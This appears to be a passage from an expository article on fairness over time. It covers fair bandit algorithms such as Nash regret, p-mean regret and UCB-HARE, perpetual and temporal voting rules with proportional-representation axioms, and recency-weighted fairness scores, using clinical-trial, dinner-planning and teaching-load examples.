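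Randomization solves this problem, at least on paper. Suppose the doctors toss a coin for each of the first 24 patients and then use the good treatment for everyone else. On average, 12 patients still receive the worthless treatment, and the coin only prevents anyone from knowing in advance which ones. But each of the 24 now has an expected outcome of about 0.5, so the geometric mean across all 1000 patients is 0.5^(24/1000), or 0.98, and Nash regret falls to 0.02.

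The algorithm of Barman and colleagues also starts with a random phase. Each patient in this phase has a 1/k chance of getting the best treatment and so expects at least μ*/k. In the second phase, the algorithm chooses the treatment with the highest "Nash confidence bound", which is

m̂ + 4√(m̂ log T / n),

where m̂ is the treatment's average result so far. The average appears under the square root as well, so a treatment that has done badly gets a smaller bonus than it would under UCB.

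Nash regret is then at most a constant times √(k log k · log T / T). An improved version ends the random phase once any treatment's total results pass a threshold, which removes the factor log k. For trials of unknown length, another version guesses the length and doubles the guess whenever the trial outlasts it, which adds a factor of log T. Nash regret is never lower than average regret, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and no algorithm can guarantee average regret below the order of √(k/T). These bounds on Nash regret therefore exceed the best possible bound on average regret by little more than a logarithmic factor.

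But the constants are large. In the basic version, the random phase lasts for 16√(kT log T / log k) patients. With two treatments, that is longer than the whole trial if there are 1,000 patients, and roughly a tenth of it if there are a million. The guarantee is therefore more informative about an online service with millions of users than about a typical clinical trial.

### Stricter scores

*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) replaces the geometric mean with any p-mean, so a designer can choose how much weight the worst-served people receive. The paper's example is a government program that tests types of solar panel on one household after another. The algorithm explores at random for a fixed period and then switches to ordinary UCB. For p between 0 and 1, regret shrinks as √(k/T), ignoring logarithms. For p below −1, the guaranteed regret shrinks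 only as √k / T^(1/(4|p|)). At p = −2, halving the guaranteed regret takes 256 times as many patients, compared with four times as many under the √(k/T) rate.

They avoid the case where UCB fails by assuming that every treatment's average result is at least a certain minimum. They consider this assumption mild because the minimum falls towards zero as T grows, but it falls slowly. With two treatments and a million patients, it is still above 1, the highest possible result, so the guarantee covers only trials with many more patients.

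In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues showed that this assumption is unnecessary. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, first gives each block of k patients the k treatments in random order, one per patient. It switches to ordinary UCB once enough patients have received some treatment and that treatment's average result is positive with high confidence, so a good treatment ends the exploration sooner. Individual patients may have negative results, such as side effects, but the analysis assumes that no treatment does harm on average. For p ≥ 0 the regret is again of order √(k/T). *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) extends the approach to options described by d numerical features, with Nash regret of order d/√T.

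For negative p, the guarantee of Welfarist-UCB gets worse as the number of treatments, k, rises. For p = −q, its regret is at most of order k^((q+1)/2) / √T. The 2025 paper calls this "no free fairness", but the result was only an upper limit on the regret of one algorithm. A better algorithm's guarantee might have worsened less with k, or not at all.

### The price of strict fairness

*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, July 2026) settled the question. It proves that for q above 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of k^(q/2) / √T, and it gives an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. For q of 1 or less, the rate is √(k/T), so it is the same whether the trial is scored by its harmonic mean (q = 1) or its ordinary mean. When q is above 1, stricter protection unavoidably increases regret, and the increase grows with the number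 of treatments.

The figures below show how many more patients a trial needs to keep the same regret when the number of treatments rises from 2 to 10. They follow from the rates and ignore logarithmic factors.

| q | Best possible algorithm | Guarantee of Welfarist-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times as many | 25 times as many |
| 2 | 25 times as many | 125 times as many |
| 3 | 125 times as many | 625 times as many |

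As q grows without limit, the score approaches the minimum, and no trial is long enough because the first patient arrives before there is any evidence. If only one of k treatments works, no method of choosing treatments can guarantee that patient more than a 1/k chance of getting it, however many patients follow.

The proof uses a needle-in-a-haystack case of this kind, in which one of k treatments has average result μ, the others have average zero, and every result includes random noise of size σ. Let s be the probability that the algorithm picks the working treatment for a given patient, averaged over which of the k treatments works. At the start, s is 1/k. The patient's expected result is μs, so the patient adds a penalty proportional to s^(−q) to the score. With ten treatments and q = 2, a patient at the start adds 100 times the penalty of one who is sure to get the working treatment.

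To raise s, the algorithm needs information about which treatment works. The paper shows that one patient adds at most λs units of information on average, where λ = μ²/(2σ²), so an algorithm that rarely picks the working treatment learns slowly. When s is near 1/k, each patient adds at most about λ/k units, and doubling s takes a little under 0.4/k units. The algorithm must therefore treat a number of patients proportional to 1/λ before s can leave its starting range. Each of those patients adds a penalty of about k^q, so the total penalty is at least of order k^q/λ.

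Averaged over T patients, this penalty produces regret of order σ²k^q/(μT), although regret can never exceed μ. Regret is small when the treatment is very effective, because it is easy to find, and when it is very weak, because missing it does little harm. Regret is largest between these extremes, where the two expressions are equal and μ is about σk^(q/2)/√T. Regret is then also of order σk^(q/2)/√T, which is the bound.

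The haystack model is pessimistic for a trial in which doctors have already screened the candidates, since having several decent treatments would make the search easier. The result still suggests that a designer who wants strong protection for early patients could test fewer treatments at once.

### An anchor for the early patients

Random exploration is wasteful under these strict scores because each patient's chance of getting the best treatment stays at 1/k until the exploration ends. The new algorithm, UCB-HARE, is designed to improve early patients' expected results before the best treatment has been identified. It looks for an anchor, a treatment already shown to have a positive average result, even if a better one exists. A mediocre anchor is enough to keep expected results away from zero, where the penalties are largest.

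The algorithm puts the treatments in random order, then takes patients in pairs. A coin toss decides which patient in each pair gets an exploratory treatment. The other gets the anchor or, if there is no anchor yet, the same exploratory treatment.

The exploration schedule favors treatments near the top of the random order. It goes through the whole numbers in turn and lists each number's divisors no larger than k. With five treatments, the list begins 1; 1, 2; 1, 3; 1, 2, 4; 1, 5. The treatment in place r comes up once every r numbers, so the first few treatments soon have enough patients for the algorithm to judge them. The algorithm keeps testing until it has an anchor and enough evidence on every treatment, then switches to ordinary UCB.

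Once the first a treatments have had enough patients, the chance that the best of the k treatments is among them is a/k. If it is, the algorithm can use it, or one nearly as good, as an anchor. Sarkar and colleagues use this to show that every patient's expected result is then at least about (μ*/4)(a/k). As a rises from 1 to k, the penalty shrinks in proportion to (k/a)^q. For q above 1, the sum of (k/a)^q over all a is at most a constant times k^q, whereas under uniform exploration the penalty stays at the full k^q for about k times as long.

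In one simulation with 200 options, five had average results of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and the rest had 10. Under Welfarist-UCB, the expected result stayed near 25, the average over all the options, throughout the exploration phase. Under UCB-HARE, it rose in steps as the algorithm found better anchors. This was a single run, but UCB-HARE also had lower regret in other simulated cases, averaged over 50 runs, and its advantage tended to grow with q. At q = 10 and q = 20, the regret of both algorithms levelled off, as expected from the argument about the first patient.

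### The trial that actually takes place

All these scores first average each patient's result over imagined reruns of the trial and then combine the patients. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a clinical trial happens only once, so its patients get one sequence of treatments. Ghosh therefore computes the geometric mean within each run, using the average quality of the treatment each patient received.

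Two ways of assigning 100 patients to treatments with average results of 0.9 and 0.1 show how much this changes.

| Method | Geometric mean of patients' expectations | Geometric mean within each run, averaged over runs | What happens in single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for the whole trial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| A separate toss for each patient | 0.5 | 0.3 | usually 0.24 to 0.37 |

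The original Nash score is the same for both methods, because every patient's expected outcome is 0.5 under each. Taking the geometric mean within each run lowers the score for separate tosses, which leave about half the patients at 0.9 and half at 0.1. But because this score is then averaged over runs, the single toss still gets 0.5, even though half the time it gives all 100 patients the bad treatment. Ghosh also proves a limit on the regret in single runs that holds for all but a chosen fraction of them.

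Under the stricter scores, giving even one patient a treatment whose average result is exactly zero makes the product for that run zero, whatever happens to everyone else, and raises regret to its maximum, μ*. Caution can't prevent this, because an algorithm can't identify a worthless treatment without trying it. Ghosh proves that no algorithm that might try every treatment can make this regret vanish in all such cases. Under the original score, the same event has little effect, because other imagined runs give that patient a better treatment.

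For this reason, Ghosh assumes that every treatment's average result is above some positive floor. The algorithm does not need to know the floor. It first gives the treatments in strict rotation, then switches to a rule based on the Nash confidence bound. Regret is again of order √(k/T), both on average over runs and with high probability in a single run. The floor affects only a smaller term, k log T · log(1/floor) / T, so lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles that term. But the floor cannot be arbitrarily low. In the case where UCB failed, the worthless treatment's average shrinks exponentially with T, so log(1/floor) grows in proportion to T and the term never vanishes.

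Barman and colleagues had already considered the within-run score, and part of their proof also covers it, but they set it aside because they wanted to judge what each patient could expect before the trial. They rejected a third version, based on patients' actual results, as unreasonable. If each result is either success (1) or failure (0), one failure makes the product zero even when every patient receives the best treatment. Ghosh's score avoids this by using treatment averages, so it doesn't measure whether anyone recovered.

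The disagreement is partly about whether patients are owed a fair chance or fair treatment in fact. If a fair chance is enough, the coin tosses that raised the Nash score in the UCB example are a real improvement. Otherwise, they only hide a loss that 12 people still suffer. Judging a trial by patients' chances suits those who agree to randomization before anyone knows the order of arrival. Judging it by their actual treatment is more informative for an auditor of a finished trial, who can see which treatment each patient received.

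### Several people in every round

A trial treats each patient once, but a system that sets the temperature in a shared office affects the same people every day, so periods and people are separate again. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) study this kind of problem, with N people and K options, in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*. They take the geometric mean across people in each round and then add up the rounds.

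Learning is much slower under this score. The best possible total regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), so regret per round shrinks only as 1/T^(1/N). Halving regret per round takes four times as many rounds with two people and 1,024 times as many with ten.

The reason is that a geometric mean is very steep near zero. In the paper's hard case, every option gives everyone but one person a full score of 1. The remaining person gets nothing from any option except one, which gives K/T, the number of options divided by the number of rounds. Suppose there are ten people, ten options and 10,000 rounds, so that option is worth 0.001 to the tenth person. Choosing it every round would give the group a score of about 0.50. But the benefit is so small that no algorithm can reliably find the option in time, and the best strategy is to choose at random. The tenth person then expects 0.0001, and the group's score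 is about 0.40. The group's score is about 0.1 lower per round because one person gets 0.0009 less. A designer who sees high regret under this score should therefore check how much each person is losing.

Earlier researchers used the plain product of people's scores, which is not steep near zero, and achieved total regret of order √T. Zhang and colleagues prove that total regret must grow in proportion to T if people's scores can change arbitrarily from round to round and the system receives feedback only on the option it chose. In that case, the system may never learn to do well. If it also receives feedback on the other options, regret of order √T is achievable again, and one of their algorithms has a guarantee that does not depend on the number of people.

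This score also treats chance differently from taking turns. Suppose one option gives the first person 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other option reverses these values. If the system tosses a fair coin each day, both people expect 0.5 and the day's score is 0.5. If it alternates, one person expects 0.9 and the other 0.1 each day, so the score is 0.3. The score is lower because it combines the two people's values within each day before combining days, so a better day later doesn't make up for a bad one.

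### Judging a decision only against earlier ones

Patients in a trial can compare their treatment with that of earlier patients, but not later ones. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, therefore call a decision fair at the time if the person receiving it is treated acceptably compared with everyone who has received a decision so far. Later decisions can be better than earlier ones, but not worse by more than an agreed margin.

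Their example is salaries. If men and women in the same role should have equal average pay, women's average in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2020, but it can be higher. A looser rule that required equality only within each year would allow everyone's pay to fall without explanation. A stricter rule that required equality across all years would freeze salaries permanently.

The standard makes learning harder because the system can't reverse a decision that benefited people. A company looking for its most profitable price can lower the price step by step, but it can't raise the price again if it goes too far. Salem and colleagues design an algorithm that takes cautious steps from slightly behind its current position. With two groups of customers and well-behaved profit functions, its total regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best achievable rate even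 without the fairness rule. For more than two groups, they prove a weaker rate, T^(2/3), and conjecture that √T is possible.

The trial of 100 patients meets this standard. The first ten expect 0.1, but nobody before them expected more, and everyone after them does at least as well. If the order were reversed, so that 90 patients expected 0.9 and the last ten expected 0.1, the last ten would have a complaint. Judging fairness at the time of decision can therefore reveal a decline that doesn't affect the p-means, which ignore order, but it does not protect the people who come first.

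It would also be hard to enforce in a trial, because doctors don't know which treatment is better for patients and can't be sure that the next one they try will be an improvement. A company already knows that customers prefer lower prices and has to learn only what is profitable.

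## A group that eats out together every week

Doctors in a trial have to learn which treatment works, but an assistant that books restaurants may already know what everyone wants. If it does, treating people fairly lowers their total satisfaction only when their tastes conflict. Suppose it books ten weekly dinners for five friends. Three always want Italian food and two always want Thai, so each dinner satisfies either three people or two.

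| Plan | Dinners each Italian lover enjoys | Dinners each Thai lover enjoys | Total | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Italian | 10 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Italian, 4 Thai | 6 | 4 | 26 | 4 | **5.1** |
| 5 Italian, 5 Thai | 5 | 5 | 25 | **5** | 5 |

Maximizing the total means eating Italian food every week, and maximizing the lowest personal count means splitting the dinners evenly. Maximizing Nash welfare, which Klassen and colleagues use in their own dinner example, gives a 6-4 split. With x Italian dinners, Nash welfare is the product of the five personal counts, x³(10 − x)², which peaks at x = 6, so each group gets dinners in proportion to its size.

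These scores add up each person's results across dinners before combining them across people. If the assistant first counts the satisfied diners each week, the worst dinner satisfies three people under the all-Italian plan and two under the others. A worst-period score would therefore favor the all-Italian plan, which gives the minority nothing. Scoring each dinner by its least satisfied guest doesn't help, because every dinner disappoints somebody, so every plan scores zero.

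### The same totals in a different order

Under the 6-4 split, the Thai lovers can also fare very differently depending on the order of the dinners. In the table, a dinner scores 1 for a Thai lover if it is Thai (T) and 0 if it is Italian (I), and γ is one half.

| Order | Average | Discounted | Recency-weighted | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I I I I I I T T T T | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 6 weeks |
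| I T I T I I T I T I | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2 weeks |

The average is the same for both orders. The Thai lovers' recency-weighted score is very high for the first order, although that score would have been zero after the sixth dinner. The second order is the same backwards, so its discounted and recency-weighted scores are equal. None of these scores directly measures how long someone has to wait.

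### Voters who gain weight while they wait

Martin Lackner proposed perpetual voting in 2020 for groups that vote repeatedly. In each round, people name every option they approve of, and a rule picks one using the current votes and past decisions. Many of these rules give each voter a weight that depends on how often past decisions satisfied them, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins.

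Lackner and Maly analyze several such rules in *Perpetual Voting* (2021). One of them, Perpetual Consensus, starts everyone with a weight of 1. After each decision, everyone gains 1, and the supporters of the winning option lose a total of n, the number of voters, in equal shares. Weights can become negative. Voters without a positive weight don't count toward the decision and lose nothing if they support the winning option. For the five friends, the rule works as follows.

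| Dinner | Weight of each Italian lover | Weight of each Thai lover | Italian total | Thai total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Italian |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Thai |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | Italian |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 3 | Thai |
| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Italian |

After the first dinner, for example, each Italian lover's weight gains 1 and loses 5/3, which leaves 1/3. After the fifth dinner, all weights return to 1 and the pattern repeats. Ten dinners therefore follow the order with the two-week wait, I T I T I I T I T I.

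Under Perpetual Reset, a simpler rule, a voter's weight rises by 1 after each disappointment and returns to 1 after each success. The friends alternate between the two cuisines and end with five dinners of each, because a voter's weight depends only on what has happened since their last success.

Perpetual PAV (short for proportional approval voting) has the opposite kind of memory. It sets a voter's weight at 1/(s + 1), where s is the number of past decisions the voter approved, so old successes count as much as recent ones, as in a running total of scores. It gives the friends a 6-4 split, but someone with many past successes can face a long wait for the next one. Suppose Ana wants Italian food, Ben wants Thai, and Cleo is happy with either. After 20 dinners, Ana and Ben have each enjoyed 10 and Cleo all 20. If Ana and Ben then both switch to Mexican food while Cleo wants only Thai, Cleo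 will lose the next 31 votes.

### Dry spells and quotas

A dry spell is a run of consecutive decisions that a voter doesn't approve. A rule has bounded dry spells if, for any given number of voters, there is a limit on how long a dry spell can last. With five voters, the limit is seven decisions under Perpetual Reset and eight under Perpetual Phragmén, a rule described below. These are worst cases, much longer than the waits in the dinner example.

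The quota axioms cover cases where each voter always approves the same single option. If g of the n voters want the same option, each one's share of k decisions is k × g/n. Lower quota requires the number of decisions each of them approves to be at least this share, rounded down. Upper quota requires it to be at most this share, rounded up. After three dinners the Thai lovers' share is 1.2, so under both axioms they should have had one or two Thai dinners.

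Lackner and Maly work out which rules meet which axioms. The second column shows the split each rule gives the five friends.

| Rule | Italian–Thai split | Bounded dry spells | Lower quota | Upper quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice (approval voting) | 10–0 | no | no | no |
| Perpetual PAV | 6–4 | no | yes | no |
| Perpetual Reset | 5–5 | yes | no | no |
| Perpetual Consensus | 6–4 | yes | no | yes |
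| Perpetual Phragmén | 6–4 | yes | yes | no |
| Rotating dictator | 6–4 | yes | no | no |

Under the rotating dictator rule, the five friends take turns choosing the restaurant. Nobody waits more than four weeks for a restaurant they like, which is the best possible limit for five voters. But each decision ignores what the other four friends want, so Lackner and Maly warn against judging a rule only by the length of these waits, known as dry spells.

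Lower and upper quota can conflict when there are many small groups. If six of ten friends want Italian food and the other four each want something different, Perpetual Phragmén selects Italian food for the first five dinners, although the six friends' upper quota is three. Perpetual Consensus never exceeds the upper quota, but it sometimes gives a group less than its lower quota. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* describes the two rules' requirements as fundamentally incompatible.

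Another axiom is that a unanimous decision should not affect the others. If everyone wants the same restaurant for a birthday, that dinner shouldn't use up anyone's turn. Perpetual Consensus meets this requirement because everyone gains 1 and loses 1. Perpetual Phragmén violates it. If two friends disagree and the first has just had a turn, the rule would normally favor the second. But if a unanimous dinner comes first, it counts entirely against the second friend, and the next vote is a tie. Somebody could exploit this by adding uncontroversial decisions to the schedule.

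All these rules also depend on people voting. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) found that absences lengthened dry spells and made representation less proportional. When they trained an AI delegate to predict each absent voter's votes, the fairness measures typically returned to about the level of full turnout.

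### Justified representation across rounds

The quota axioms don't apply when people's tastes change from week to week. In 2021, Laurent Bulteau and colleagues adapted a more flexible standard, justified representation, from committee elections. It protects any group whose members sometimes agree, with no need to define the groups in advance. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one of the same options. If s people out of n agree in t rounds, their claim is q = t × s/n, rounded down. The standard has three versions, which count success differently.

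| Standard | Requirement for every group |
|---|---|
| Justified representation (JR) | If q is at least 1, some member approves at least one decision |
| Proportional JR (PJR) | At least q decisions each have the approval of some member |
| Extended JR (EJR) | One particular member approves at least q decisions |

Over the ten dinners, the Italian lovers have a claim to six and the Thai lovers to four, so PJR and EJR both require the 6-4 split. JR is much weaker and allows nine Italian dinners and one Thai. If the Thai lovers agreed in only five of the ten weeks, their claim would fall to two dinners.

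An outcome can satisfy PJR but not EJR when members of a group also have separate tastes. In an example from AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), five friends plan five outings, and three of them would enjoy the cinema every week, which gives them a claim to three outings. One of the three also likes karaoke in week 2, and the other two like pool in week 3. If the group goes to the cinema, karaoke, pool, golf and bowling, in that order, the plan satisfies PJR because at least one of the three enjoys each of the first three outings, but it fails EJR because none of them enjoys more than two.

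A group's claim depends on how often its members agree because a more generous promise can be impossible to keep. Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, give a case with 12 voters and six rounds. In the first round, three groups of four each want a different option, and in every later round all 12 voters want different options. Suppose any two people who agreed at least once had a claim based on all six rounds, which is 6 × 2/12 = 1 decision. The first decision satisfies one group of four. In each of the other two groups, at least three people would then need a decision of their own, because otherwise two people who had agreed would get nothing. That takes six more rounds, and only five remain.

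Bulteau and colleagues proved that a PJR outcome always exists, but their method for finding one could take exponentially long. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) showed that the Phragmén rule finds one quickly. For each decision, the rule divides a load of 1 among the supporters of the winning option, and it picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible. At the first dinner, Italian would put a load of 1/3 on each of its three supporters and Thai would put 1/2 on each of its two, so Italian wins. At the second, Italian would raise its supporters' loads to 2/3, while Thai would still put 1/2 on each of its own, so Thai wins.

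This rule uses no information about future votes or the number of rounds, so PJR holds whenever the friends stop. EJR is harder to guarantee. Proportional approval voting achieves it by choosing the whole sequence at once, counting each person's first success as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. This requires everyone's future votes in advance, and no rule can always achieve EJR without them, even if the number of rounds is known.

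### What the guarantee leaves open

Justified representation counts successes over the whole sequence, so six Italian dinners followed by four Thai ones meet all three standards. In *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023) point out that the rounds in Bulteau and colleagues' model can be rearranged freely. They distinguish global standards like these from local ones, which apply at set intervals, and from frequency-based ones, which limit how long a person can go without doing well.

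Checking PJR after every dinner rules out the block of six Italian dinners, because the Thai lovers have a claim to one of the first three dinners. But the order T I T I I I I T I T meets PJR and both quotas at every stage, and it still has four Italian dinners in a row. The Thai lovers get two of the first three dinners, and the assistant can count these against the weeks that follow.

A stricter test applies proportionality to every run of consecutive rounds. The Thai lovers would then be entitled to at least one of any three dinners in a row. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) prove in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* that a simple rule achieves this when people's first choices in each round cover only two options. Before each dinner, every friend receives one fifth of a token. The cuisine whose supporters hold the most tokens in total wins, and those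 supporters together give up one token, or all they have if it is less.

With three cuisines, the test can be impossible to pass. Suppose three friends want Italian food, two want Thai and one wants Mexican. Every two dinners in a row must include an Italian one, every three a Thai one and every six a Mexican one. But a Mexican dinner in the middle of the schedule needs an Italian dinner on each side, so those three dinners include no Thai. Hazon and colleagues show that their rule never falls more than one round short in such cases.

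### The price in total welfare

In the dinner example, requiring proportionality lowers the best total of satisfied places from 30 to 29 under JR and to 26 under PJR. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies how large this loss can become. The price of a standard is the best unconstrained total divided by the best total that meets the standard, in the worst case.

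For n people and r rounds, with r at least n and everyone approving something in each round, Teh proves that the price of JR is at most

r / (r − n + 2√n − 1).

This bound is nearly exact, and it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The price of PJR and EJR, however, can remain of order √n even when there are several times as many rounds as people.

In a dining club with 100 members, for example, ten might share a favorite restaurant, while each of the other 90 has a favorite that nobody else likes.

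| Dinners | Best total | Best total under JR | Best total under PJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |

JR requires 90 dinners that please only one person, however long the club lasts. Over 1,000 dinners, this reduces the total by about 8%. Under PJR, each of the 90 members has a claim to one dinner in every hundred, so the highest total possible without PJR stays at about 5.3 times the highest total possible with it.

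Teh measures the loss in satisfied places, which assumes that a tenth Italian dinner is worth as much to one person as a first Thai dinner is to another. PJR causes the five friends no loss in Nash welfare, because the 6-4 split already has the highest Nash welfare score. Teh leaves the loss under other measures of welfare to future work.

These results describe worst cases, and the loss can be much smaller in practice. Chandak and colleagues applied several rules to ballots from elections in California and Colorado, treating each office or ballot measure as one round. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option each time, with almost the same average satisfaction.

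They also tested AI models as voters. The models predicted how people in different countries would answer the Moral Machine survey, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country behaved much like majority choice. Training a separate model for each country and combining their votes proportionally gave more equal results, with slightly lower average satisfaction.

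## Stakeholders who join late or leave

The same five friends dine together every week, but most AI systems serve a changing group of users. New users have no history with the system, and dissatisfied users may leave, which removes their low scores from the average.

### Alice's ten-day start

Kumar and Yeoh describe a case in which Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins. Suppose a system hands out one unit per step and, once Bob joins, tries to keep the lower of their two totals as high as possible. If the whole past counts, Alice has ten units and Bob has none when he joins, so Bob receives every unit for the next ten steps. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who received her units while Bob was absent.

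Their alternative is the recency-weighted total, in which remembered benefits fade:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where Zₜ is a person's remembered total after day t and uₜ is the benefit received that day. With γ = 0.9, Alice's ten units count as 6.5 when Bob arrives. Her remembered total then shrinks while his grows.

| After day | Alice's remembered total | Bob's remembered total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 | 0 |
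| 11 | 5.86 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 5.28 | 1.90 |
| 13 | 4.75 | 2.71 |
| 14 | 4.27 | 3.44 |
| 15 | 3.85 | 4.10 |

Bob draws level with Alice after five days, when she has received ten units and he has received five. They take turns from then on, so the five-unit difference is permanent, except that it rises and falls by one unit as they alternate.

Kumar and Yeoh suggest choosing γ by its half-life, the number of steps after which a benefit counts half as much as it did at first. The half-life is ln(½) / ln(γ).

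| γ | Half-life in days | Alice's ten units count as | Days until Bob draws level | Lasting gap in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3 | 7 to 8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 7 | 3 to 4 |
| 1 | no fading | 10 | 10 | 0 to 1 |

Fading treats Bob's absence the same as neglect. If Bob had been there from the start and the system had ignored him for ten days, the remembered totals would be identical, and he would still get only five days of compensation. A system that recorded when each person joined could tell the two cases apart by comparing benefits only on days when both people were present. Bob would then receive nothing extra if he were a newcomer and full compensation if the system had ignored him.

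### Why a long memory is hard to learn with

Kumar and Yeoh argue for fading mainly on computational grounds. A fading total stays below a fixed limit of u_max / (1 − γ), where u_max is the largest benefit a person can receive in a day. With at most one unit a day and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10. In Alamdari and colleagues' full-memory method, each person's total is part of the situation the system has to learn about. Kumar and Yeoh prove that the number of possible situations then keeps growing.

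The proof divides the range of possible totals into steps of a fixed size. After T days, each person's total can be as high as T × u_max, so the number of steps per person grows in proportion to T. The system has to cover every combination of the n people's totals, so the number of combinations is the number of steps per person raised to the power n. If ten people can each gain up to one unit per day and totals are rounded to whole units, there are about 10²⁰ combinations after 100 days and 10⁴⁰ after 10,000. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the number of combinations stays at about 10¹⁰.

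Storing averages instead of totals doesn't solve the problem. An average stays within a fixed range, but the system also has to store the number of days averaged, which grows without limit. The newest day also counts for less and less in a plain average, falling to a thousandth of the result after 1,000 days, whereas its weight in a fading average never falls below 1 − γ.

The proof is about storing the totals themselves. A maximin rule needs only each person's lead over the lowest total, which the Min memory in the doughnut simulation stored. These leads stay small as long as the system keeps the totals roughly equal.

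Kumar and Yeoh also ran learning experiments with ten people. At each step, a system chose two of them to receive an item. The benefit of an item varied at random between 0 and 1 for most people, but always fell between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged people. The training reward gave a weight of 0.9 to the change in a fairness score and 0.1 to the benefit delivered at that step. The fairness score was either the lowest remembered total or Nash welfare. Each system trained for a million steps, divided into episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every configuration ten times.

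Without memory, the system learned to pick the two advantaged people every time. With full recall, it was fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the system without memory. Systems with fading memory could learn fair behavior at every length, although the best γ depended on the fairness score. A γ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but scoring by the lowest total required 0.99, because that score gives no reward unless the worst-off person gains.

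Kumar and Yeoh measured results by people's true totals, with no fading. By that measure, in long episodes, a system that faded past benefits produced more equal totals than one that counted them all in full. Someone who believes every past benefit should count could therefore still train a system with fading and then judge it by the unfaded totals.

The experiments are weaker evidence that full recall cannot work. Every system trained for a million steps, which allows 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the poor performers seemed to be catching up when training ended. They also kept the same ten people throughout, so they did not test how a trained system treats a newcomer.

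### Debts that fade before anyone repays them

Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give a formula for fairness with a fading history and illustrate it with teaching loads. A university assigns three courses a semester to two lecturers. Over the past four semesters, the first lecturer taught 2, 1.5, 3 and 2 courses and the second taught 1, 1.5, 0 and 1, so the first has taught five more. The fairness score is

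1 − (highest load − lowest load) / total load,

where a course taught k semesters ago counts as γᵏ courses. The university chooses the schedule that maximizes teaching quality plus a constant, β, times this score. A higher β means that it accepts a larger loss of quality to repay old imbalances sooner.

If the whole past counts, splitting the next three courses equally scores 0.67, because the gap of five remains and the total rises to 15. Giving all three to the second lecturer scores 0.87. With quality set aside, the university would give the second lecturer all three, then 2.5 of the following three, which closes the gap, and split the work equally after that.

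Suppose instead that the university splits the courses equally from now on. The first lecturer will always have taught five more courses than the second, yet the score rises towards 1. Torres and colleagues calculate how long the score takes to reach 0.99 for three values of γ. The last column of the table shows the gap that would remain if the university always chose the schedule with the highest fairness score, moving courses in half-course steps.

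| γ | Semesters of equal teaching until the score reaches 0.99 | Gap left if the university maximizes the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 courses |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 courses |
| 0.9 | 26 | 1 course |
| 1 | 163 | none |

At γ = 0.25, the old gap of five courses counts as only 0.44. Moving half a course from one lecturer to the other changes the gap by a whole course, so any correction would lower the score. Torres and colleagues describe a smaller γ as compensating for past unfairness faster, but here the first lecturer gets no compensation. Even at γ = 1, the score slowly improves under equal teaching, because the same five courses become a smaller share of a growing total. An evaluator who wants to know whether anyone has corrected the imbalance should look at the gap in courses as well as the score.

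Fading can reverse who appears to be worse off. Suppose one nurse works a hospital's night shift for 30 nights in a row, and another works the next ten. At γ = 0.9, the first nurse's remembered load is then 3.3 and the second's is 6.5. A scheduler that evens out remembered loads would give the next night shift to the first nurse, who has already worked 30.

A planner who knows the date of a review can exploit recency weighting by imposing harms early. At γ = 0.9 per day, a harm 44 days before the review has less than 1% of the weight of one on the day of the review. For serious harms, an evaluator can keep a separate, undiscounted record or report the worst period alongside the recency-weighted score.

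### When people change their minds

So far, fading has applied to benefits and burdens that people actually had. Another reason for recency weighting is that people's preferences change, so old evidence about what they want goes out of date.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to training language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the answer that people preferred. It normally weights every comparison equally. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's contribution by γ once for every time step since it was made, so recent choices influence the model most.

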